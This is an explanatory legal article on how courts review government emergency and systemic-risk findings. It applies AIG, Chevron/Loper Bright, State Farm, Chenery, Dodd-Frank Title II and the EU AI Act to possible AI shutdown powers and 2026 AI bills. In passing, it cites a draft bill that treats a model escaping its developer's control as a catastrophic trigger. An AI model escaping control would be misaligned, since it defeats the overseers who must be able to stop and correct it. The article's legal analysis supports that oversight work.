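# Court challenges to government systemic-risk and emergency findings, and what they mean for AI developers

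## What an emergency finding is and how a court reviews it

An emergency finding is an official's formal conclusion that the conditions a statute sets for using emergency powers exist. Governments make such findings about financial panics, epidemics and foreign threats. A systemic-risk designation is a similar formal finding that trouble at one firm, or from one product, could damage a whole system such as the economy. Either finding lets officials take actions against a company that the law would not otherwise allow, such as placing it under special supervision or ordering it to stop an activity.

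A company can ask a court to undo the finding or the measures based on it. American judges consider whether the company may sue, whether the law permits the measure, whether the official reasoned soundly from the documents, and whether the official followed a fair procedure, rather than whether they would have made the same finding.

### How a statute ties a power to a finding

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the US central bank lend to businesses that are not banks. Under the text that the Federal Reserve publishes, its Board of Governors may authorize such a loan only "in unusual and exigent circumstances" and with the votes of at least five members. In 2008 the borrower also had to secure the loan to the lending reserve bank's satisfaction and show that it could not get adequate credit from other banks, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Starr International Company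 v. United States* (2017). A challenger can therefore look for a defect in the claimed circumstances, the vote, the borrower's showing or what the officials did with their authority.

The Federal Reserve used this power in September 2008 to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, and the government received 79.9% of the company's equity in return. A trial court found the rescue terms illegal in 2015, but the Federal Circuit vacated that ruling two years later because the claim belonged to AIG, not to the shareholder who had sued. The appeals court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the equity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*), so the 2015 ruling is not binding.

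The other example is designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US financial regulators. The Council can place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision, as it did with the insurer MetLife. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chairperson's and bars the Council from delegating the decision. The Council must determine that distress at the company, or the nature of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". It can therefore act before a danger arrives, whereas the Federal Reserve needs circumstances that are already unusual and exigent before it lends. Small differences in statutory wording like this determine how much an agency has to prove.

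### What an AI emergency certification would be

An AI emergency certification is a government finding that an AI model or event is dangerous enough to trigger special powers, whichever statute grants them. It could let officials halt a training run (the long computation that produces a model), block a release, or take control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run it. Taking control of the weights is the hardest of these to reverse. A developer can restart a halted run or release a blocked model later, though with some loss. If officials have held a copy of the weights, a court can order them to delete it but will struggle to confirm that no other copy exists.

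As of December 2026, no federal AI statute provides for such a certification by name. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and on 4 December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described three frontier-AI bills as proposals. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, comes closest to providing for a certification. The version described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A lawyer should also check state laws and the annual defence authorization acts for narrower powers before telling a client that none exists.

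The government has stopped AI models without any such statute. In June 2026 it placed export controls, which are normally used for trade and security policy, on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call the episode a standoff. According to dates Anthropic gave in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to both models stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. For now, then, a developer should expect any certification to rest on a general statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

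### An invented case

To see how the four questions apply, suppose Congress has passed a short law that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model's release for up to 90 days if the Secretary finds that the model poses an imminent danger to critical infrastructure. The Secretary signs a four-page finding about a model built by a company called Larkfield, and orders the company to hold back the release and hand over a copy of the weights.

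The Secretary had two test reports. In the first, government testers got the model to shut down a simulated power-grid controller. In the second, they tried again with Larkfield's misuse filter switched on, and every attempt failed. The Secretary relies on the first report in the finding and does not mention the filter.

### May this party sue?

Standing is a party's right to bring a particular claim. The party has to show that the measure harmed it and that the claim is its own to bring. Larkfield will have little trouble, since the order names it and stops its product. Its shareholders may lose just as much money, but they face the objection that defeated the AIG shareholder. A hospital that had planned to use the model also has a real loss, but it would have more to prove because the order is addressed to someone else. Judges decide standing before the other issues. If a party lacks it,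 they dismiss its claim and the order survives, even if it was flawed.

### Does the law permit the measure?

An authority challenge is a claim that the statute does not permit the measure, however good the reasons for it. Larkfield has an obvious one, because the invented law lets the Secretary suspend a release, but the Secretary has also demanded the weights. Government lawyers would reply that the power to suspend includes the power to take the weights into safe custody, since a suspension achieves little if thieves can steal the model from the developer in the meantime. Larkfield would answer that Congress could have written "take custody" into the law and did not.

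In 2024 the Supreme Court gave judges, rather than agencies, the final choice between those readings. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether a fisheries agency could make herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a reading is not permissible "if it is not the best." The government had argued that agencies know their subjects and that an unclear statute often leaves a policy choice to them. Roberts answered that judges can learn from an agency's experience without being bound by it, and that unclear wording doesn't prove Congress meant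 to hand the decision to the agency.

That helps Larkfield on the weights but less on the suspension, because *Loper Bright* left much deference in place (deference is the weight a court gives to the government's judgement in place of its own). Courts still review an agency's fact-finding and policy choices deferentially. The best reading of a statute may also be that Congress gave the agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

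Emergency statutes do not fit neatly on either side of this line. The meaning of "imminent" is a question of law, which the judge will decide. How soon Larkfield's model might bring down a power grid is a prediction about facts, on which the Secretary gets more latitude. Whether these facts amount to an "imminent danger" falls between the two, and both sides can find support in the 2024 opinion. In it, the Supreme Court acknowledged cases from the 1940s in which judges had deferred to officials applying a broad statutory term to particular facts, such as whether a railroad that burned its own coal counted as a coal "producer". It also said that courts had been far from consistent about this. A government lawyer will therefore want a statute with the words "if the Secretary determines", which suggest that Congress assigned the judgement to the official. A company's lawyer will argue that even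 those words have an outer limit, which the judge must identify.

### Was the reasoning sound on the record?

If the law permits the measure, the judge turns to the reasons for it. This part usually has no witnesses. The judge works from the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided. In Larkfield's case the record includes both test reports, which is why the second one matters so much.

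The usual test is arbitrary-and-capricious review, named after words in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. The standard account of it comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision normally fails if it

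- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- reached a result so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

In 1977 the US road-safety agency required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It expected airbags in 60% of cars. By 1981 manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency concluded that the rule might no longer save many lives and repealed the entire rule. The Court found this arbitrary. The problem with detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting automatic belts, but it didn't justify giving up on airbags, which the agency itself had judged effective and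 had not considered requiring on their own.

Larkfield would say that the Secretary has made the same mistake. The first report shows danger from an unfiltered model, which may justify stopping its release, but the Secretary never considered allowing a filtered one. The government could fairly reply that this kind of review is narrow. A judge may not substitute a personal view of the risk for the Secretary's, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm* that it would uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if the agency's path can reasonably be discerned. Even a clumsy paragraph about the filter would probably have been enough, but the Secretary's decision to say nothing about it is much harder to defend.

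Suppose the government's lawyers now tell the judge that the filter doesn't matter, because anyone who stole the model could remove it in an afternoon. Even if that is true and is the best argument in the case, the judge will normally disregard it as an after-the-fact justification, because the Secretary did not give that reason when deciding.

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission refused to let those shares convert into new stock on the same terms as other shareholders', saying that it was only applying fairness principles the courts had already established. The justices found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then defended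 its decision by citing its long experience of reorganizations. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had authorized the Commission to make a judgement based on that experience, but the Commission had not done so, and judges could not make the judgement on its behalf.

A company that wins on this ground may still face the same result later. After its loss, the Commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) sets out an agency's options after such a loss. The department had ended a programme protecting about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children, and the only reason it gave was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, a new secretary added policy reasons. The justices disregarded them because an agency cannot add new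 reasons to an old decision. They held that it can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, following whatever procedure a new decision requires.

A win on reasoning is therefore worth less to Larkfield than a win on authority. After losing on reasoning, the Secretary could sign a second finding within days, address the filter and the thieves in two paragraphs, and suspend the release again. But a better explanation could not give the Secretary power to take the weights if the statute does not.

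### Was the procedure fair?

The last question is how the official reached the decision. A company normally expects notice of what the government proposes to do and why, and a chance to answer before the decision is final, though the statute may require more or less than this. In an emergency, officials often act first and hear from the company afterwards, and the dispute is then about whether the danger left no time to hear from it first.

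If Larkfield first saw the two test reports when the government filed the record in court, it can complain that it had no chance to respond to them. The government would probably argue harmless error, the rule that a mistake does not undo a decision if it made no difference to the outcome. Larkfield would then have to say what it would have told the Secretary, and it can answer that it would have pointed to the second report.

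## Finding the law, the court and the deadline

A developer's first task is to find out which statute the government has used, because the statute determines which court can hear the case, how long the developer has to file and what test the judge applies. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic received two letters from the Department of War, one citing 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other 41 U.S.C. 4713. Each designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain US government systems on security grounds. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal trial court in northern California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The California judge temporarily blocked the first designation, and the D.C. Circuit later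 upheld the second.

The deadlines also differed widely. Anthropic had 60 days to challenge the section 4713 designation, which gave it until early May. Section 3252 sets no deadline, so the general six-year limit on suits against the United States applied, and the company could have waited until 2032. A lawyer who assumed the six-year limit covered both designations could have missed the 60-day deadline and lost the chance to challenge the section 4713 designation.

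Officials do not always name the statute when they act. The President and the Secretary of War announced their measures against Anthropic on social media on 27 February, five days before the letters arrived. A company in that position should ask for the legal citation in writing. If the answer is unclear, it can file in each court that might have jurisdiction before the earliest deadline.

A case filed in the wrong court can be dismissed even if its argument is strong. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law does not authorize tariffs, but it also ordered the dismissal of a suit by the toy company Learning Resources because only the Court of International Trade could hear the case. Other importers had made the same argument in the trade court and won. Federal judges can sometimes transfer a misfiled case instead of dismissing it, but a company with a halted product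 would still lose time.

### Laws that could carry an AI finding

If a statute has no review provision of its own, a company normally sues the agency in a federal trial court (district court) under the Administrative Procedure Act. The company has six years to sue, and the judge applies arbitrary-and-capricious review. The table compares five existing legal routes with that pattern.

| Law | Who decides | What the official must find | Court | Time to file | Review that the law bars |
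|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, with the National Emergencies Act | The President, who usually leaves the detailed orders to a department | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and a declared national emergency about it | District court; the Court of International Trade for tariff disputes | Six years | No general bar, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President's own acts |
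| Defense Production Act | The President, who has delegated most powers to department heads | That the order is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence; extra findings about scarcity before controlling the civilian market in a material | District court | Six years | No general bar, but the Act frees its regulations from the usual rule-making procedure |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Secretary of War or the head of a military department | That the measure is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk to national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | District court | Six years | Bid protests (challenges to contract awards), if the official has restricted disclosure of the reasons |
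| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The head of the agency doing the buying | The same two points, in writing | D.C. Circuit | 60 days from notice | All other judicial review |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department, usually through its Bureau of Industry and Security | No single finding; the control must serve the Act's security or foreign-policy aims | District court, for the few claims that remain | Generally six years | All review under the Administrative Procedure Act |

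Both supply-chain statutes require officials to consider less intrusive measures that might address the same danger. The statutes' reach is narrow. As the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), section 4713 allows actions that include barring an agency's contracts with a supplier and barring subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. A developer can lose a great deal of business this way, but these bars do not stop a training run or a public release. Section 4713 also departs from the usual test, because a companion provision lets judges undo an arbitrary action and also one that lacks substantial support in the record or in classified material that the government gives the court.

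The Defense Production Act is more useful to a government that wants to use a model than to one that wants to stop it. Congress wrote it in 1950 to get military goods made, so it lets the President put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026 the Secretary of War threatened to invoke it against Anthropic during the dispute over contract terms, according to Wiley Connect. President Biden had earlier used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report large training runs, under a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a company that receives an order should check that the power was in force when the order was issued.

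Export controls come closest to a power to stop a model, and the government used them that way in June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They can also disrupt business inside the United States, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. A developer may therefore be unable to let its foreign engineers work on its own model.

They also leave a company with the fewest arguments in court. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile maker challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. Because Congress had excluded ordinary review, the D.C. Circuit considered only whether the department had plainly broken a clear command in the statute, and decided that the company was unlikely to show this. A company can still bring constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in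 *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to bar them. Larkfield's best point about the suspension is that officials ignored a test report, but under this law that complaint would probably fail before a judge read the report.

### Why judges rarely question a declared emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the President declare a national emergency but does not define one, so a challenger who argues that conditions are no longer an emergency has no statutory definition to cite. The President must name the statutes that the declaration will activate, and the declaration lapses unless the President renews it each year. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has continued through annual renewals for more than four decades.

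Judges also point out that Congress gave itself the job of supervising these declarations. The Act requires each house to consider every six months whether to end an emergency. The original version let Congress end one without the President's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot use that kind of veto. Congress now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the President can veto it. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override it.

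Congress could not end the border emergency, and environmental groups asked a court to do so. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), a district judge in Washington held that whether the border situation was an emergency was a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In defense of this approach, the government argues that the President has access to intelligence, must act quickly and answers to voters, while a judge has no legal standard for how bad things must be. Challengers reply that if the President alone decides whether an emergency exists, the power is in practice unconditional.

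The challengers have some support from an older case, *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), in which the Supreme Court considered a rent-control law for Washington that depended on a wartime housing emergency. Justice Holmes wrote that a court need not accept an obviously mistaken declaration, and the Court sent the case back for evidence on whether the emergency had ended. But that declaration was made by Congress and concerned local housing, and judges have been much more cautious about questioning a President's declarations on foreign threats.

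Companies have had more success when they accepted the emergency and challenged the measure taken under it. In 2020 judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects personal communications and the exchange of informational materials. Neither judge had to decide whether Chinese technology posed an emergency. In 2025 the trade court went a little further and held that certain tariffs failed to "deal with" the declared threat of drug trafficking, as the same Act requires, although the higher courts decided the case on another ground.

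Larkfield would therefore probably gain nothing by arguing about whether AI is a national emergency. It would do better to argue that a model built in the United States is not a threat from abroad, or that the order reaches property in which no foreigner has an interest. Both limits are in the statute, so a judge can apply them. The government would have a reasonable answer if foreign spies had tried to steal the model or foreign customers had paid for access to it, but it is unclear how much of a foreign connection would be enough.

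### Review in 24 hours

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 shows how fast Congress has been willing to make a court decide. It lets the government close a failing financial company and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that winds up failed banks, in charge of it. Congress wrote it after the 2008 crisis for companies whose ordinary bankruptcy might spread panic. The process runs as follows:

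1. The Federal Reserve's Board and the FDIC's board recommend the takeover, each by a two-thirds vote. Other officials take the FDIC's place in the vote if the company is mainly an insurer or a securities broker.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and makes seven findings. They include that the company is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm US financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
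3. The Secretary notifies the company. If its board consents, the FDIC takes over without going to court. If not, the Secretary files a petition under seal, so that the public cannot see it, in the federal district court in Washington.
4. The judge holds a confidential hearing at which the company may oppose the petition. The judge may examine only whether two findings are arbitrary and capricious: that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a "financial company" as the Act defines the term.
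5. If both findings survive, the judge must authorize the takeover. If either fails, the judge must give written reasons, and the Secretary may immediately correct the petition and file it again.
6. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the law grants it automatically and the liquidation begins.

The company has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which may review only the same two findings. No court may suspend the takeover during the appeal. Even if the company wins, the FDIC may already have sold most of the company's assets.

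Thomas Merrill and Margaret Merrill set out the constitutional objections in *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority: Too Big for the Constitution?* (2014). They argue that a day is too short for a fair hearing when the company may first learn of the petition when it is filed, and that the automatic grant gives a court's approval to a decision no judge has made. The secrecy also prevents creditors and shareholders, who stand to lose money, from opposing a petition they do not know about. Anyone who recklessly discloses the petition risks up to five years in prison.

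The narrow scope of review may be the more serious problem. The judge cannot examine five of the Secretary's findings, including the most contestable one, that the company's failure would endanger the financial system. A company could therefore lose even with convincing evidence that its collapse would harm only its own investors.

Supporters of the procedure argue that if word got out that the government wanted to close a company, its lenders would withdraw their money, as in a bank run, and the company would fail before a judge could review the government's finding. Regulators can already take over an ordinary bank without a hearing and leave it to sue afterwards, so Title II gives a company more protection than a bank gets. The courts have not settled the argument. A Texas bank and several states challenged Title II, but in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015) the D.C. Circuit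 held that the states could not yet sue over a liquidation that might never happen. No Treasury Secretary filed a Title II petition in the law's first fifteen years.

A 24-hour deadline would suit AI less well than banking. A judge can often tell from a company's accounts and unpaid debts whether it is close to default, but there are no equivalent records for a dangerous model. If government testers and the developer disagree about whether a misuse filter would work, the judge may need to hear from both sets of engineers. A law that counts silence as approval would favour whichever side did not need the judge to understand the dispute.

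### Review clauses in the 2026 AI proposals

The proposals for a federal AI law differ most on whether officials must persuade a judge before or after they stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would first have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to order the suspension, and no other part of the government could suspend a model, CNA reported. The danger would have to be imminent and foreseeable, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

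A company would usually prefer this arrangement because its model stays available until the government has made its case. The News International noted that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Requiring the government to go to court first does not guarantee a thorough review. The Treasury Secretary must do so under Title II, but the judge may examine very little. The wording of the legal test the judge applies would therefore matter to a developer as much as the rule about who must file.

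The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional emergency order based only on a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. The sponsor's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the risk must be "present or impending" and gives casualty and damage thresholds close to those in Anthropic's draft.

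Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This exception may not cover a developer that accepts the law as valid but complains that the Secretary unfairly refused it a hearing.

The developer can ask the department for an expedited hearing instead. It must apply within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Many companies get less information from an agency, but the Secretary who issued the order also decides the challenge.

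Suppose the Secretary serves Larkfield with a provisional order on 1 March. If Larkfield applies for a hearing on the last permitted day, 11 March, the decision may not come until 10 April, and the order can last until its 45 days run out on 15 April. If Larkfield applies on 2 March, the decision is due by 1 April and the order lapses no later than 8 April, unless a final order replaces it first. Having the application ready on the first day therefore brings the provisional order's latest end date forward by a week.

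Once the order is final, Larkfield can sue in the district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test and also checks that the order is lawful. Filing suit does not pause the order. To pause it, Larkfield needs a stay, a court order suspending the government's decision while the case is heard. Either side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Larkfield can challenge that finding separately.

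The bill sets no deadline for the suit, but ignoring the order and waiting to be prosecuted is a serious mistake, because a developer cannot dispute a final order's validity when the Attorney General sues to enforce it. Meanwhile, the developer faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals who wilfully violate the order risk up to 10 years in prison.

The rule on provisional orders also leaves a gap, because no judge examines the evidence for an order that the Secretary lets lapse without issuing a final one. The export controls on Anthropic's two models lasted 18 days in June 2026. Under the July text, the Secretary could impose a halt of that length with a provisional order, then lift it without having to defend the facts in court. The Secretary could not keep repeating this, because a second provisional order over the same activity needs materially different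 facts. Supporters can reasonably say that a few weeks of unreviewed delay is acceptable if the danger is real and the technical assessment is unfinished. But the delay could cost a developer about to release a product more than any other part of the process.

In return, developers would get protection against improvised measures. The bill makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once if an official tried to use another law for that purpose. But the protection depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials who restricted a model to keep it from a foreign rival could argue that the rule did not apply.

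These clauses may change. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, but its full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors promise "due process" and emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" in the announcement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The announcement does not say which court would hear a challenge or when. Those questions need early answers because, as Hashim and colleagues point out, the Commerce Secretary would receive the halting power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the law without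 a review clause, a developer could take the ordinary route described above and sue in a district court within six years.

The MONITOR Act would raise a different difficulty, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, a judge can let a release go ahead by suspending the order that blocks it. But if a judge suspends a refusal under the MONITOR Act, the developer still has no approval. The developer would need the judge to order the agency to make a new decision, or a first one if the agency has delayed deciding. The Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but judges are reluctant to set an agency's priorities.

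A November 2026 report by California officials suggests a simpler compromise. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, it recommends that a state order halting a model take effect immediately, but that the developer be able to go straight to court for a temporary injunction. Officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The recommendations have no legal force unless the state's legislature adopts them, but they show that a law can let officials act immediately without the FRONTIER Act's delay before a judge can look at the evidence.

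### The European route

The European Union's AI Act already has a systemic-risk class for general-purpose AI models. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in that class, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below that threshold based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. A designated model can stay on the market, but its provider must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

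Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Two weeks is very little time to run new tests, so a provider should assemble its evidence while the model is still training. A provider that may want to sue later should make its argument when it notifies, because otherwise there may be no Commission decision for a court to review.

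A provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can also ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. This request does not replace a court challenge, which the provider must file within two months of learning of the decision, plus a standard ten-day extension. The case goes to the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to EU decisions. Appeals on points of law go to the Court of Justice. As in the United States, filing a challenge does not suspend the decision.

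Two 2025 judgments under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggest how such a case might go. That Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando on the basis of about 83 million users. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and it argued that only people who saw the other sellers' material should count. It estimated that number at about 31 million, based on the share of sales. In September 2025 the General Court rejected the challenge, holding that the Commission could count all the users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the other sellers' material.

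Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that a large online shop does not endanger society as a large social network might, and that the extra duties violated its rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfered with that freedom but held that lawmakers had wide discretion to decide that very large marketplaces pose systemic risks, for example by exposing many people to illegal goods.

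An AI provider would probably have as little success arguing that 10^25 operations is an arbitrary number. Lawmakers need a workable cut-off, and the judges were unwilling to replace one merely because it caught a company that considered itself harmless. But unlike the law Amazon challenged, the AI Act lets a provider show that a model over the threshold is an exception. In 2024 the General Court found that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had not produced enough evidence to rebut a somewhat similar presumption under the Digital Markets Act. That suggests an AI provider would also find it difficult, though the two laws measure different things and a good set of safety tests may be more persuasive than an argument about market power.

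Zalando's defeat matters to any provider that wants to argue that some of its computing, such as an abandoned training run, should not count towards the threshold. The provider will need logs that separate that computing from the rest, because a court may otherwise allow the Commission to use the total.

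## Who may sue and what winning is worth: the AIG rescue case

A challenger in the right court must still show that the claim belongs to it, and it should work out early what it would gain by winning. The AIG shareholders won at trial, but the judge awarded them no money, and they later lost on appeal.

### The rescue and the lawsuit

AIG had sold contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage-related debt. When the housing market collapsed, the buyers could demand cash from AIG as security. According to the trial judge's opinion in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015), AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) on Friday 12 September 2008 that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Its estimate rose to $45 billion by Sunday and to at least $75 billion by Monday, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.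 No private lender would supply the money.

On Tuesday the Federal Reserve's five governors unanimously approved the $85 billion loan. AIG would pay about 12% interest, plus fees, on top of giving up the 79.9% equity stake. Other troubled institutions, such as Morgan Stanley, were borrowing at 3.25% to 3.5%. Officials gave AIG's directors about two hours to accept and told the chief executive that he would lose his job. Eleven of the twelve directors voted yes because they thought bankruptcy would be worse.

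The equity term then became harsher. The governors had approved warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and understood that AIG's shareholders would have to approve them. Under the final agreement of 22 September, AIG instead promised the government voting preferred stock in exchange for $500,000 and the commitment to lend. Wheeler found that officials had arranged the takeover to avoid a shareholder vote. AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, and by December 2012 the government had sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion, according to the Federal Circuit.

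Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the United States in November 2011 in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. Starr's chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. About 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. Starr also sued the New York Fed in New York, alleging that it had breached duties to shareholders. Starr lost that case and, in 2014, the appeal.

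Starr challenged the terms of the rescue but not the emergency finding. It accepted that the loan was "ostensibly designed" to protect the economy, but alleged that the government had used "unlawful means". The word "ostensibly" suggests some doubt about the government's motives, but none of Starr's claims required the judge to find that there was no emergency. Judge Wheeler treated the crisis as real, citing testimony from Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, that twelve of the thirteen most important US financial institutions had failed or were at risk of failing.

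Disputing the emergency would also have hurt Starr. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and without the loan Starr's shares would probably have been worthless. The case is therefore a poor guide to how judges review an emergency finding. It is more useful to a company that accepts the emergency but objects to what officials demanded in response.

### Why the trial judge found the equity term illegal

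Starr made two alternative claims under the Fifth Amendment, illegal exaction and taking. An illegal exaction is money or property that the government took or demanded without legal authority. A taking is a lawful seizure of private property for public use, for which the government must pay. The same act cannot be both, so once Wheeler found that the government lacked authority, he did not need to decide the taking claim.

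Wheeler agreed that section 13(3) let the Federal Reserve lend to AIG and charge interest, but the section does not mention taking shares in the borrower. The government relied on a phrase that makes these loans "subject to such limitations, restrictions, and regulations" as the governors prescribe, and on another section that gives the reserve banks "incidental powers" needed for banking. Wheeler answered that an incidental power can only help an agency use a power it already has. He considered owning and running an insurer a separate activity from lending to one.

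The government could not defend the shares as collateral either, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, and the government kept the shares and sold them. Wheeler also cited a 1945 law that prevents government bodies from taking control of a corporation without express permission from Congress.

Internal documents helped Starr. The day after the rescue, a lawyer at Davis Polk, the firm advising the New York Fed, wrote that the government "is on thin ice and they know it." Legal advice is normally confidential, but the government had called two of the firm's lawyers as witnesses and asked them about their advice. Wheeler ruled that by doing so the government had given up confidentiality for the firm's other communications about the rescue. An official who wants to cite helpful legal advice in court should first check the rest of it, which may also have to be disclosed.

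*Brief of Amicus Curiae Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2015), which the New York Fed filed in the appeal as an interested outsider, defends the equity term. It argues that the statute does not limit payment for a loan to interest, and that if it did, ordinary lending fees would be illegal too. The brief also explains why AIG got different terms from other borrowers. AIG's loan was the largest rescue loan in history, and the company had never accepted the supervision that banks accept in return for access to emergency credit. Officials also worried about moral hazard, the danger that investors will take bigger risks if they expect the government to save them.

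Judge Evan Wallach, who wrote a separate opinion in the appeal, also thought the equity term was lawful. Section 13(3) requires a borrower to secure the loan "to the satisfaction of" the reserve bank, and he read this as giving the bank wide discretion over the form of security. He added that a regulation under a similarly worded law lets ordinary national banks take stock warrants as payment for a loan. He rejected some of the internal evidence because the Federal Reserve memoranda Wheeler had quoted were drafts by junior staff, and the general counsel had crossed out parts of them.

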